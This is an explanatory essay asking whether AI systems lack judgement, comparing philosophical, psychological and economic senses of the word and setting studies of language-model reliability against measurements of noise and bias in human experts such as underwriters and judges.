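# Do AI Systems Lack Judgement? Human and Machine Reliability Compared

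## What does it mean to have judgement?

Judgement is the capacity to reach a fitting conclusion where no rule settles the matter. The word can also mean a single conclusion of that kind, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a prison sentence. People often say that artificial intelligence (AI) systems lack judgement, usually as a reason to leave some decision to humans. But philosophers, psychologists, economists and AI companies each give the word a different meaning, so a system or a person could have judgement in one sense and lack it in another.

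A doctor is seeing an 84-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. The guideline recommends a blood thinner, because her condition can cause a stroke. But she has fallen three times since the autumn, once hitting her head, and a blood thinner makes a bleed inside the skull more dangerous. She lives alone, and she has told the doctor that she fears a nursing home more than dying. The guideline recommends taking falls into account but gives no further detail. In a ten-minute appointment, the doctor will do at least six different things, each of which someone calls judgement.

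The AI systems that people now compare with such a doctor are mostly large language models. Developers train these models to continue text, then to follow instructions and solve tasks. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps towards a goal. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the company's staff at first copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into a text editor. Anthropic's agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

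### Rules, experience and commitment

The doctor first has to decide whether the guideline applies to this woman. Immanuel Kant identified judgement with this step in 1781. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* gives his definition as "the capacity to subsume under rules", which means recognising that a rule covers a particular case.

Kant argued that no set of rules can supply this capacity. Suppose doctors misapply the hospital's guideline, so the hospital issues a second one on when to apply the first. Each doctor must now recognise which cases the second guideline covers, and a doctor who cannot do that will need a third. Each new guideline raises the same problem, so at some point somebody has to see that a case fits without looking up another rule.

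Kant concluded that teachers can pass on rules but not judgement, which develops only with practice. He described physicians, judges and statesmen who know excellent rules but still misapply them. Some lack the natural talent, so they understand a rule in general but cannot tell whether a particular case falls under it. Others have had too little practice on real cases. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement, but that they seldom meet the conditions of a rule exactly, and that people who rely on them start to treat principles as formulas.

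The regress argument seems sound, but it shows only that explicit instructions run out. A talent, a habit, or a mechanism that nobody has written down as rules could then take over. The argument therefore counts against a system that can only look up instructions, but not against other kinds of machine.

*Nicomachean Ethics*, written more than two thousand years before Kant, describes practical wisdom as a reasoned capacity to act well with regard to what is good or bad for people. Aristotle argued that it requires general knowledge but depends more on knowledge of particulars, which comes from experience. Someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. This was also why he thought young people could be gifted mathematicians but not practically wise, since a clever boy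 can grasp abstractions but needs years to become familiar with particulars. Practical wisdom lets a doctor who has looked after many frail patients notice that the blow to the head matters more than the number of falls.

Aristotle added two conditions that make practical wisdom hard to infer from results. First, it requires a good aim, unlike cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever aim one has set oneself. Aristotle concluded that nobody can have practical wisdom without being a good person. Second, it requires sound reasoning, so reaching the right action through a false step does not count as excellent deliberation. A doctor who withholds the blood thinner because she misread the chart has deliberated badly, even if withholding it turns out to be best for her patient.

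Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto, sets a still stricter standard for judgement. In the talk abstract *Reckoning and Judgment*, he contrasts two kinds of intelligence. He uses "reckoning" to mean skilled calculation over representations by a system with no commitment to whether they fit the world. Judgement is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation.

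Smith explained the commitment in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. If he saw the coffee cup on his desk leap two inches into the air, he would not believe his eyes. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, because impossible things do not happen and an apparent impossibility is a sign of a mistake. Doctors similarly suspect the blood sample when a laboratory reports a potassium level that should have put a patient in intensive care, but the patient is sitting up and chatting. For Smith, a being with judgement defers to the world over its own picture of the world because something is at stake for it. He also gives a version of Kant's point. A child left in charge might protest after a catastrophe that he did everything he was told, but this fails as a defence because nobody can say in advance everything that matters.

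Smith holds that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to this. But he is describing people at their best, and calls judgement a standard to which human thinking must aspire. The standard is also hard to test, because a machine that queried the potassium result would outwardly meet it, and Smith could still deny that the machine cared about the answer.

### Estimates, payoffs and goals

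*Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, has a far less demanding definition of judgement. Lyne's notes on the book quote it as "measurement in which the instrument is a human mind". Before the doctor can decide anything, she needs some idea of how likely her patient is to bleed. If she settles on 4 per cent over the next year, that estimate is a judgement in this sense. Kahneman told the bank UBS that to judge is to assign a value on a scale, such as a probability or a size, and that uncertainty sets judgements apart from other measurements.

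On this definition, anyone who can produce an estimate has judgement, and the only open question is how large their errors are. Kahneman told UBS that people can reduce the scatter in their judgements but can remove it only by handing the decision to a rule or an algorithm, and that the decision is then no longer a judgement problem. A machine would therefore lack judgement by definition, which might be an advantage because its decisions would not have that scatter.

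Measurement presupposes something to measure. The chance of a bleed is arguably a quantity of that sort. How bad a bleed would be for this woman, compared with a stroke or a nursing home, is a different matter, and here the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb place the word. In their model a person chooses an action *x* while the world is in some unknown state *θ*, and receives a payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*). A prediction is a signal *s* that improves her beliefs about the state, which become *F*(*θ* | *s*). She then picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

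max over *x* of ∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ* | *s*)

Standard decision theory assumes that the payoff function *u* is known. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) drop that assumption. Someone has to work out what each action would be worth in each state, which takes time and effort, and they call this work judgement. They describe current AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction.

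They illustrate the difference with a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A prediction gives the probability of fraud, but the bank must also know how much it loses by approving a fraudulent payment and how much by turning away an honest customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that approving a fraud costs nine units and turning away an honest customer costs one. The bank should refuse any payment with a probability of fraud above 10 per cent. If turning away an honest customer costs three units instead, the threshold rises to 25 per cent, although the predictions have not changed.

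The model's algebra shows how much the value of prediction depends on judgement. Let a safe action have a payoff of *S*, and a risky one a payoff of either *R* or *r*, where *R* > *S* > *r*. A person who has done no work on the payoffs knows only that the risky action is better with some probability *v*, whatever the state. Its expected payoff is then *vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* in every state, so learning the state does not change her choice. Similarly, if a doctor could predict every bleed and every stroke but had no idea how bad either would be for the patient, her predictions would not help her decide what to do.

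The economists state that their 2019 model assumes only humans can do this work, and none of their results supports that assumption. In another paper, Agrawal and colleagues conjecture about what will happen when AI learns to predict human judgement. If a machine could reliably predict how this patient would rank a stroke against a nursing home, much of what they call judgement would become prediction.

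The doctor might also decide that the blood thinner is the wrong topic for today, because the falls are the real problem and she would do better to spend the ten minutes finding out why they happen. AI companies increasingly use "judgement" to mean this choice of what to work on. Anthropic distinguishes three levels of task among its own engineers. A new employee fixes an export button reported as broken. A more experienced one hears that the network slows down under heavy load and designs the investigation. The most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. The company says that its models now need people to supply the goal but no longer the method, and that "large performance gaps persist" in choosing goals. Under "research taste and judgment", it includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

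This comes close to Aristotle's distinction between achieving a goal and choosing a good one, but it doesn't require moral goodness. Unlike Smith's ideal, it allows degrees. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another skill that AI systems fail at initially and later acquire, and it reports an early test of how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. The company has a commercial interest in that view, although admitting a gap goes against that interest.

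For each sense of judgement, the table lists what would be evidence that a system lacks it. The last column is a rough assessment because nobody has surveyed most of these capacities.

| Sense of judgement | What would show that a system lacks it | Do most people have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applying rules to cases | It follows a guideline in a case that the guideline plainly was not meant for, or finds exceptions everywhere | Yes, in familiar matters; knowing the rules does not guarantee it |
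| Practical wisdom | It states sound principles and misses the facts that matter here, or pursues a bad end with skill | In part, and late; Aristotle denied it to the young |
| Commitment to the world | It accepts an impossible reading and does not look for the mistake | At their best |
| Measurement by a human mind | Being a machine is enough; without the word "human", failing to give any estimate | Yes, with errors of very different sizes |
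| Working out what outcomes are worth | It gives probabilities and cannot tell which error would be worse for the person concerned | Yes for their own affairs, with effort; less surely for other people's |
| Choosing goals | It does assigned work well, then picks trivial problems or persists with a dead end | Some do; Anthropic associates it with its most senior staff |

Arguments about AI often shift from one sense of judgement to another. Someone may start by arguing that AI falls short of Smith's ideal, which a tired doctor at the end of a night shift also fails to meet, and end by recommending who should apply a guideline. But a system may sort patients well even if it has no commitment to the world. Its record of sorting patients also doesn't show whether it can tell which problem deserves attention.

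### How good is a single judgement?

Whatever judgement turns out to be, people can compare the conclusions it yields, mostly using six terms. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right or, for estimates, their closeness to the true value. Bias is the average error, in one direction, of a set of judgements. Noise is unwanted variation among judgements of the same case. Sibony, in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, stresses the word "unwanted" because variety is sometimes welcome; but if two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong.

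*Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, uses a stopwatch game to show the difference between bias and noise. The player starts a stopwatch and, without looking, tries to mark five laps of exactly ten seconds. Suppose the laps are 9.1, 9.6, 9.3, 9.8 and 9.2 seconds. Their mean is 9.4, so the player has a bias of 0.6 seconds on the short side. The laps also scatter around that mean, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a second. This scatter is the noise, and a player could eliminate it without eliminating the bias, or the reverse.

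Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If the doctor says "70 per cent" about a hundred different diagnoses, about seventy of them should be correct. She can be well calibrated without being very accurate, provided she admits how unsure she is. Consistency means giving the same result for the same case, so a doctor who reads one scan differently on Monday and on Thursday is inconsistent, which adds to the noise. Investigators can check for noise and inconsistency without knowing the right answer, as Kahneman pointed out to UBS, but they need the right answer to measure accuracy, bias and calibration. That matters in fields such as sentencing, where no one can look up the right answer.

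Reliability is the broadest of the six. It is how dependably a process gives acceptable answers in the conditions where it is used, and it covers how often, how consistently, how predictably and how badly the process errs. Two doctors may each be right 95 times in 100. In the other five cases, the first orders a test that the patient did not need. The second occasionally prescribes ten times the proper dose, to patients with nothing obvious in common. The doctors are equally accurate, but most patients would prefer the first.

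## Do AI systems lack judgement by nature?

People who say a chatbot has poor judgement may only mean that it gives bad answers, which a better chatbot would fix. Some critics make the stronger claim that no system of this kind could have judgement, however good its answers became. They usually argue that AI systems make foolish mistakes, that nothing is at stake for them, or that they produce answers by a process that is not judging. A separate argument is that people should not let machines make certain decisions, whatever machines can do.

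### Foolish mistakes

The simplest argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems make foolish mistakes.
2. Anything that makes foolish mistakes has no judgement.
3. Therefore AI systems have no judgement.

The first premise is true, so the argument depends on the second. Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, compares calling AI stupid because it can't count the b's in "blueberry" with calling Einstein stupid because he could barely dress himself. Miessler suggests that a hundred security experts would give enormously different answers about how to assess the same target, and that one expert's answers would also vary across ten assessments over a few months. People who list their favourite restaurants on Monday give a different list on Wednesday, and they rarely know mid-sentence what their next word will be, but nobody concludes from this variation and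 unpredictability that humans lack judgement.

Miessler offers anecdotes rather than measurements, but a few real cases are enough to refute a premise about "anything". How often people err matters a great deal for other purposes.

Scott Alexander makes the same reply through satire. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?* is an imaginary podcast in which God defends human beings as a promising new technology and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, dismisses them. Iblis concedes that humans can answer maths problems in controlled situations but denies that they understand maths, because people who can solve a familiar school problem fail at an unfamiliar one that needs the same operation. He adds that they can't even work out that two one-pound objects weigh the same if one of them is bricks. He also asks a woman with a doctorate to draw Europe from memory and treats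 the map as evidence against her. God responds much as an AI developer might, saying that humans have a small working memory, that one embarrassing failure came from an obsolete version, and that performance keeps improving.

People have real failings in maths, and critics of AI describe language models in very similar terms. But people still understand some maths, so such failings can't show that a mind understands nothing. Likewise, failings of judgement can't show that a mind has no judgement.

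This parity reply defeats the argument from error, but it doesn't establish that AI systems have judgement, since a random number generator also gives inconsistent answers and has no judgement. A critic could repair the argument by pointing out that some machine errors are so strange that no competent person would make them, which may suggest that the machine works differently. The critic would still need a reason to think that working differently means not judging.

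If wrong answers don't prove that an AI system lacks judgement, its defenders can't cite right answers as proof that it has any. Aristotle made the same point about right actions reached through a false step in reasoning. Examples of human folly, however many, therefore can't refute arguments about what a system is or how it reaches its answers.

### Nothing at stake

Smith's argument is of this kind. He holds that all existing AI is reckoning, or calculation without commitment to the world.

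1. A system has judgement only if it is directed at the world itself, distinguishes things from its representations of them, has something at stake, and can tell the actual from the possible and the impossible.
2. A system that only manipulates representations does not meet these conditions.
3. AI systems, old and new, only manipulate representations.
4. Therefore they have no judgement.

The doctor with the 84-year-old patient illustrates the conditions. The patient's chart lists three falls. The doctor reads this as a report about the woman's life, so if the woman says she fell only twice, the doctor suspects the chart is wrong. She can imagine a fourth fall without believing it happened, and if the chart dated a fall to next year, she would know the date was a typing error. She would also mind if the patient came to harm. In Scientific American, Smith requires that the system itself be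 vulnerable to real threats and that it "give a damn", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland.

Smith supports the third premise with a short history of the field. Early AI systems made long chains of logical inferences over a few strongly related variables, while machine learning makes shallow inferences over a huge number of weakly related ones. He thinks the newer method succeeds because the world doesn't come divided into objects and properties. People divide it up, or "register" it, in ways that depend partly on their interests, culture and projects. A program that reads X-rays can retain the density, contrast and shape of a tumour instead of reducing the image to "lung cancer", which Smith considers an undeniable strength. But both methods work on representations that somebody gives them, and he denies that faster processors, more data and better algorithms will produce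 a system equal to humans.

Smith thinks judgement also includes checking whether the categories we use fit the world. For example, the category "falls" might cover both a trip over a rug and a faint caused by a patient's heart. A doctor with judgement can see when the category is misleading and stop using it. Smith argues that no set of concepts is enough to determine in advance when she should do this, because no model of the world is complete.

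Smith's first premise sets a standard for judgement that, as he accepts, people often fail to meet. A hospital that reserves a decision for humans gets only the judgement they exercise that day. To defend this policy, Smith would need to know how often people exercise judgement well and what happens when they don't.

It is also unclear why judgement should require all four conditions. Smith traces AI's original idea of intelligence to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", and a follower of Hobbes would reject the distinction between reckoning and judgement. A utilitarian might reject it too, because utilitarians think the right action is the one with the best consequences. Finding that action takes information and calculation, and caring about the result may get in the way. There is also a risk of defining judgement as whatever machines still can't do, which would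 make the claim that they lack it true by definition. People in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries admired feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but arithmetic came to be regarded as mindless once machines could do it.

Smith's distinction would be most useful if people could use it to decide which tasks to keep for themselves. He fears that they will give machines tasks that need judgement, but he gives no test for identifying those tasks. Calculating the woman's risk of stroke from a standard score looks like reckoning, and deciding whether to give her the drug looks like judgement. Checking whether the score suits someone who has just hit her head could be either. One possible rule is that decisions need judgement if they are political, meaning that they settle whose interests count, and only reckoning if they are technical. That rule might leave almost every task to people,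 because many apparently technical choices, such as how many false alarms a fraud detector may raise, also settle whose interests count.

For someone assigning work, how often a worker makes mistakes and how much harm the mistakes do seem more relevant than whether the worker cares. Suppose doctors make the wrong choice for 8 patients in 100, and each mistake does one unit of harm. A machine makes the wrong choice for 4, but each of its mistakes does three units. The doctors cause 8 units of harm and the machine causes 12, so the doctors are the better choice even though they make twice as many mistakes. If each of the machine's mistakes did one and a half units of harm, it would cause 6 in total and be the better choice.

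Smith reasonably answers that somebody must decide what counts as a mistake and how many units of harm to assign to a nursing home. Agrawal and colleagues call this judgement, and the calculation can't replace it. But the person who sets the values need not handle every case, so Smith's answer supports a role for human judgement without showing that a human should treat each patient.

The third premise looks less secure for AI agents than for the image classifiers Smith had in mind. An agent that writes a program can run it, see it fail and revise its plan. Smith could object that an error message is just another representation, but so is the laboratory report from which a doctor learns a patient's potassium level. If contact with the world through instruments is enough for the doctor, Smith needs another reason why it isn't enough for the agent.

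Smith's remaining condition, having something at stake, is the one that current systems most clearly fail, but its link to good decisions is also the weakest. The doctor can lose her licence, her reputation and her sleep, and it's hard to identify anything comparable for a language model. Stakes give people a reason to check their work, but they also distort it, as when a doctor orders a needless scan because she fears a complaint. Although having something to lose may matter for deciding whom to hold responsible, it isn't obviously necessary for reaching a fitting conclusion.

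### Answers without judging

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that the deficiency in judgement lies in how a language model produces an answer.

1. People judge through perception, memory, causal reasoning and self-monitoring, which allow the world to correct them.
2. A language model predicts likely text and has no such mechanisms.
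3. An answer that comes about without these mechanisms is not a judgement, even if it is right.
4. Therefore language models do not judge.

They divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that people and models part ways at every one.

| Difference | People | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and intentions in a situation | Cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words |
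| Experience | Draw on remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Follow surface correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgement | Must always produce an output |
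| Value | Commit themselves, and bear the consequences | Predict the next token |

The case rests on a description of how models generate text. Let *c*ₜ = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ) be the text so far, made up of *t* tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one from that distribution:

*w*ₜ₊₁ ~ *P*( · | *c*ₜ)

A language model draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this as a random walk on a graph, where each answer is one path. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, and nothing in the drawing step separates them. A "hallucination", or fluent invention, is therefore part of the model's normal operation. Answers are true when the patterns in text happen to match the facts, or when an outside mechanism, such as a document search, constrains the model.

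They call the resulting condition "epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users feel they know something without having done the work of judging it. In their view, accurate answers don't solve the problem, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. The parity reply therefore cannot answer this argument.

The description of sampling is correct, but it covers only the final step. The part that matters for judgement is the calculation of *P*, which comes before it. Suppose the text so far reports an alarming potassium level in a patient who is sitting up and chatting. A model that gives a high probability to "the sample was damaged" must have used the conflict between the two facts, though the formula doesn't show how. The formula contains no step for checking the truth, but neither would a description of a doctor's speech as a sequence of muscle movements.

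Cabitza and Colombo (2026) make a similar objection in *Beyond Epistemia*. They argue that each probability depends on the changing context and on representations the model builds over many layers, not on fixed links between words. Even a perfect account of how the model produces text, they say, would not show what that text is worth as knowledge, just as an account of how ink settles on paper would not show whether a legal argument is sound.

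Whether models have anything like the missing mechanisms is therefore an empirical matter. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely", so that a model's "I'm not sure" is only a form of words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, reports evidence against such an absolute claim. The researchers traced internal activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. When a question concerned a person, a pathway for declining to answer was active by default, and features that responded to familiar names switched it off. If the model recognised a name but knew little else, the pathway could switch off wrongly, and the model then made something up. The model therefore had a crude and fallible monitor of what it knew. Anthropic was studying its own product, and its method gave a satisfying explanation for only a minority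 of the prompts the researchers tried.

Behavioural tests support the same conclusion. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models may miss sarcasm, read a threat such as "say that again and see what happens" as neutral, and lose track of false beliefs where young children succeed. They acknowledge some progress on sarcasm but call it fragile. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises an earlier comparison of three models with 1,907 people. GPT-4, a model from 2023, did at least as well as people at irony, hints and strange stories, matched them on false beliefs, and did worse only at recognising a faux pas. The paper also summarises a study in which six models averaged 81 per cent on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with a human average of 56 per cent taken from the tests' original validation studies.

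The models may have merely learned how correct answers to well-known tests usually sound, since discussions of these tests are common in their training text. But a defender of the seven differences can't dismiss correct answers about false beliefs for this reason and still use wrong answers on similar tests as evidence that a mechanism is missing.

### How models and people rated the news

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of the two processes. Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six language models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable or unreliable, without defining reliability. NewsGuard, a company whose analysts rate news sites against published standards, had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

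The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable outlets. They did worse with the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. This may be partly because a homepage seldom shows everything NewsGuard considers, such as who owns the outlet and how it corrects errors. The researchers also compared the models' judgements of 916 of the outlets with ratings from a second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. The models were often more than 90 per cent accurate on outlets of high or low credibility but much less consistent on those in between.

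The researchers then withheld the homepage and supplied only the web address. They scored the results with F1, which equals 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both misses and false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini only from 0.79 to 0.77. Much of the apparent assessment of the page may therefore have been recall of the outlet's reputation.

To compare procedures, Loru and colleagues had 50 members of the public and a set of agents running on another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, follow the same steps. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups could complete the task for 27 Italian outlets. The agents caught every unreliable outlet but rejected many reliable ones. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rated as unreliable 77 per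 cent of the outlets that the people considered reliable.

Almost all the people and agents ranked factual accuracy first, but their other rankings differed. The agents consistently placed transparent ownership among their top three criteria, whereas people rarely chose it and gave more weight to emotive language and professional writing.

Loru and colleagues infer that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors" instead of contextual reasoning. Their earlier preprint, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), says without hedging that such associations "replace contextual reasoning". Quattrociocchi, who worked on both versions, goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He writes that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place", and that people in the experiment considered external facts, prior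 events and experience. But according to the published study, its human participants often relied on surface cues and intuition.

Using different cues is weak evidence that one side is not judging. Professional fact-checkers also look into who owns an outlet, so on this point the agents resembled the experts more than the public did. If using the wrong cues showed a lack of judgement, that would count against the 50 participants more than against the agents.

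A bigger problem is how Loru and colleagues interpret the criterion that people and agents both ranked first. They take people's choice of factual accuracy as likely to reflect deliberation, but attribute the agents' same choice to word associations learned in training. Their evidence for the second reading is indirect, such as the keywords that models gave to explain their verdicts. The experiment found the same top criterion in both groups and did not examine the internal processes behind either choice. Loru and colleagues began with a view about which group deliberates, so the experiment can't serve as independent proof of that view.

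The result for web addresses is more revealing, though it can also be read innocently. A media editor who recognises a newspaper's name can have an opinion of it without reading the front page, and people would call that experience. But a reputation can be out of date, and an assessor relying on it would go on trusting a respected local paper that had been sold to a propagandist. A sharper experiment would put a fraudulent homepage under a trusted name to test whether the name or the page determined the verdict.

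Some of the study's evidence does point to poor judgement in Kant's sense. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues suggest that extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so models confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that share some of its vocabulary. If so, the models are applying a rule of thumb to cases it doesn't fit. People make the same mistake about strangers every day, so a system can make it in one area without being incapable of judgement by nature. The models are also old, and 27 outlets are too few to support much generalisation.

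### Does it matter how the answer came about?

The third premise of the argument from process is that an answer reached without the right process isn't a judgement, even if it is correct. Quattrociocchi supports this idea in Scientific American with an imaginary doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned exactly how a diagnosis sounds. He suggests that patients who found this out would feel that something essential was missing.

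Most people probably would feel that, but the example combines two worries. The first is that the doctor will fail when a case differs from the written ones, perhaps because patients describe pain badly and only an examination reveals the problem. This worry is about reliability, and we could test it with unusual patients. The second is that the doctor isn't really judging, even if no such failures occur. Suppose the bookish doctor's patients, including the unusual ones, lived longer than other doctors' patients. Some people would still deny that the doctor was using judgement, but it's hard to see why a patient should choose another doctor for that reason.

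The warning about epistemia is partly about users, and that part is persuasive. Someone who accepts a fluent answer without checking it has not evaluated it. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis has not evaluated it either, but assumes that the doctor did. A user of a language model needs to know whether anyone, or anything, has checked the answer.

Cabitza and Colombo argue that checking happens in the whole practice around an answer. They accept the warning about epistemia and agree that a language model has no lived world and no responsibility for its text. But they object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has colleagues, instruments, records and institutions with a model on its own. Individual people reason from mere correlations, rationalise, and express too much confidence. Human knowledge is often reliable because other people keep written records, repeat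 experiments and review each other's work. A telescope doesn't see as an astronomer does, and a database has no memory of its own past, yet both contribute to knowledge when people control how they are used.

A fair comparison would therefore set the doctor, with her laboratory and colleagues, against a model with its search tools and whoever checks its output. Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipate part of this argument, claiming that search tools and external memory make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". That seems too hasty, because a tool that finds the patient's current potassium level gives the system information it didn't have, which can contradict a wrong answer. An experimenter can observe whether the system then corrects itself.

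Cabitza and Colombo's proposal works best where people still interpret what the model writes. They ask which operation people have delegated, under what constraints, and who remains responsible for interpreting and verifying the output. If an agent reads the chart, chooses a drug and sends the prescription before anyone looks, nobody checks the decision unless the agent does.

### Decisions that machines should not make

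A person could accept that AI is as capable as its defenders say and still object to it making certain decisions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give some tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them. His examples included the work of judges and psychiatrists. He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in such work, but thought that it would do so on grounds no human being should accept.

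His argument can be reconstructed as the claim that some decisions about a person require the understanding that comes from living a human life. A computer has not lived one, however capable it is, so people should not give it those decisions. This conclusion is about what people ought to do, so benchmark results could not refute it. The parity reply does not answer the argument either, because even a foolish human judge has lived a human life.

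But acting on this argument could harm people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human judges wrongly imprison 5 defendants in every 100, and a machine would wrongly imprison 3. Keeping the human judges would then mean two more wrongful imprisonments for every 100 defendants. Someone who agrees with Weizenbaum may accept this, but owes those two people an explanation, which would have to be extraordinarily good if the figures were 30 and 3.

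The argument also needs a way to identify the protected decisions, and Smith had difficulty providing one. Sentencing seems a plausible candidate, sorting the post does not, and the decision about the blood thinner falls somewhere in between. The 84-year-old woman might want a human to hear her fears, even if a machine could predict her wishes perfectly. She might equally want whoever makes the fewest mistakes. If the choice is hers, Weizenbaum's objection gives her a reason to refuse the machine, but it doesn't give her doctor a reason to refuse on her behalf.

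## How reliable is human judgement?

Anyone who wants to reserve a decision for people should know how well people make it. Psychologists have measured this since at least the 1950s. They give several professionals the same case and compare their answers, or they compare professionals' predictions with what later happened and with the predictions of a simple formula. The professionals often do worse than they and their employers expect. But experienced people are very good at some kinds of work, and researchers have a fair idea of why.

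### The error equation

Suppose an insurance claim is really worth £100,000, and three adjusters separately value it at £90,000, £110,000 and £130,000. Their errors are −£10,000, +£10,000 and +£30,000. Their average valuation is £110,000, so they have a bias of +£10,000. Their valuations also scatter around that average, by −£20,000, £0 and +£20,000.

Statisticians often summarise errors by squaring each one and taking the average, which gives the mean squared error. Here it is (100 + 100 + 900) / 3, or 366.7. Doing the same with the scatter gives the variance, (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or 266.7. The noise is the square root of the variance, about 16.3. Bias and noise together account for the whole error:

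mean squared error = bias² + noise²

366.7 = 100 + 266.7

This always holds. Let *T* be the true value, *m* the average estimate and *x*ᵢ the estimate of one judge. That judge's error splits into two parts:

*x*ᵢ − *T* = (*m* − *T*) + (*x*ᵢ − *m*)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(*m* − *T*)(*x*ᵢ − *m*). The deviations from an average add up to zero, so the cross term disappears when we average over all the judges, leaving bias squared plus noise squared.

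The insurer can use the equation to decide where to spend its money. If training corrected the adjusters' average but left their valuations as scattered as before, the mean squared error would fall from 366.7 to 266.7. If the insurer left the bias alone and halved the noise, it would fall to 166.7. The insurer could also use the average of the three valuations, 110. Averaging removes the scatter among the adjusters but not the bias they share, so the squared error would fall to 100.

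Squaring errors assumes that an overpayment is as harmful as an equal underpayment, and that an error of 30 is nine times as harmful as an error of 10. An insurer might accept that, but a doctor may think it much worse to underestimate a patient's risk of bleeding than to overestimate it.

### Underwriters and judges

Kahneman and his co-authors call their test for noise a noise audit. Two of them ran one at an insurance company, giving identical cases to many employees. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the underwriters, who set the price of a policy, differed by a median of 55 per cent, and the claims adjusters by 43 per cent. If we measure the gap against the average of the two prices, 55 per cent means that one underwriter asks £10,000 for a policy and another asks about £17,600. The researchers also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how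 much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

One executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The figure is a guess, but it has a sound basis. The company loses customers when it charges too much and loses money on claims when it charges too little, so the errors don't cancel out. Kahneman recalled in an interview with Frueh (2022), *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that the company had been completely unaware of the problem.

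Two underwriters might disagree about a restaurant for several reasons. One may charge more for everything, which is level noise. One may be especially worried about kitchens, though no stricter than her colleague overall, which is pattern noise. Or she may have had a bad morning and would have given a lower price on Thursday, which is occasion noise. If the three are independent, they combine in the same way as bias and noise:

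noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Criminal sentencing provides the best figures for the first two. In 1979 interviewers took 16 invented cases to federal judges across the United States. Each case had seven facts, including whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud, the offender's age and record, and the amount of money involved. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the answers of 208 judges. The average prison term was seven years. In one case the average was 1.1 years, but one judge chose 15. Kahneman told UBS that two of these judges, picked at random, differed by about four years on average.

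Clancy and colleagues worked out how much of the variation in prison terms came from each source.

| Source of variation in prison terms | Share |
|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% |
| Some judges being harsher than others across all cases (level noise) | 21% |
| Judges reacting differently to particular facts (pattern noise) | 23% |
| Combinations of facts, and whatever remains | 11% |

The biggest source of pattern noise was the type of crime. Some judges thought robbery far more serious than fraud, while others saw less of a difference. A rough calculation from the published sums of squares puts the level noise at 2.7 years and the pattern noise at 2.8, which combine to about 3.9. So even if every judge had adopted the same average severity, the total noise would have fallen only from 3.9 years to 2.8.

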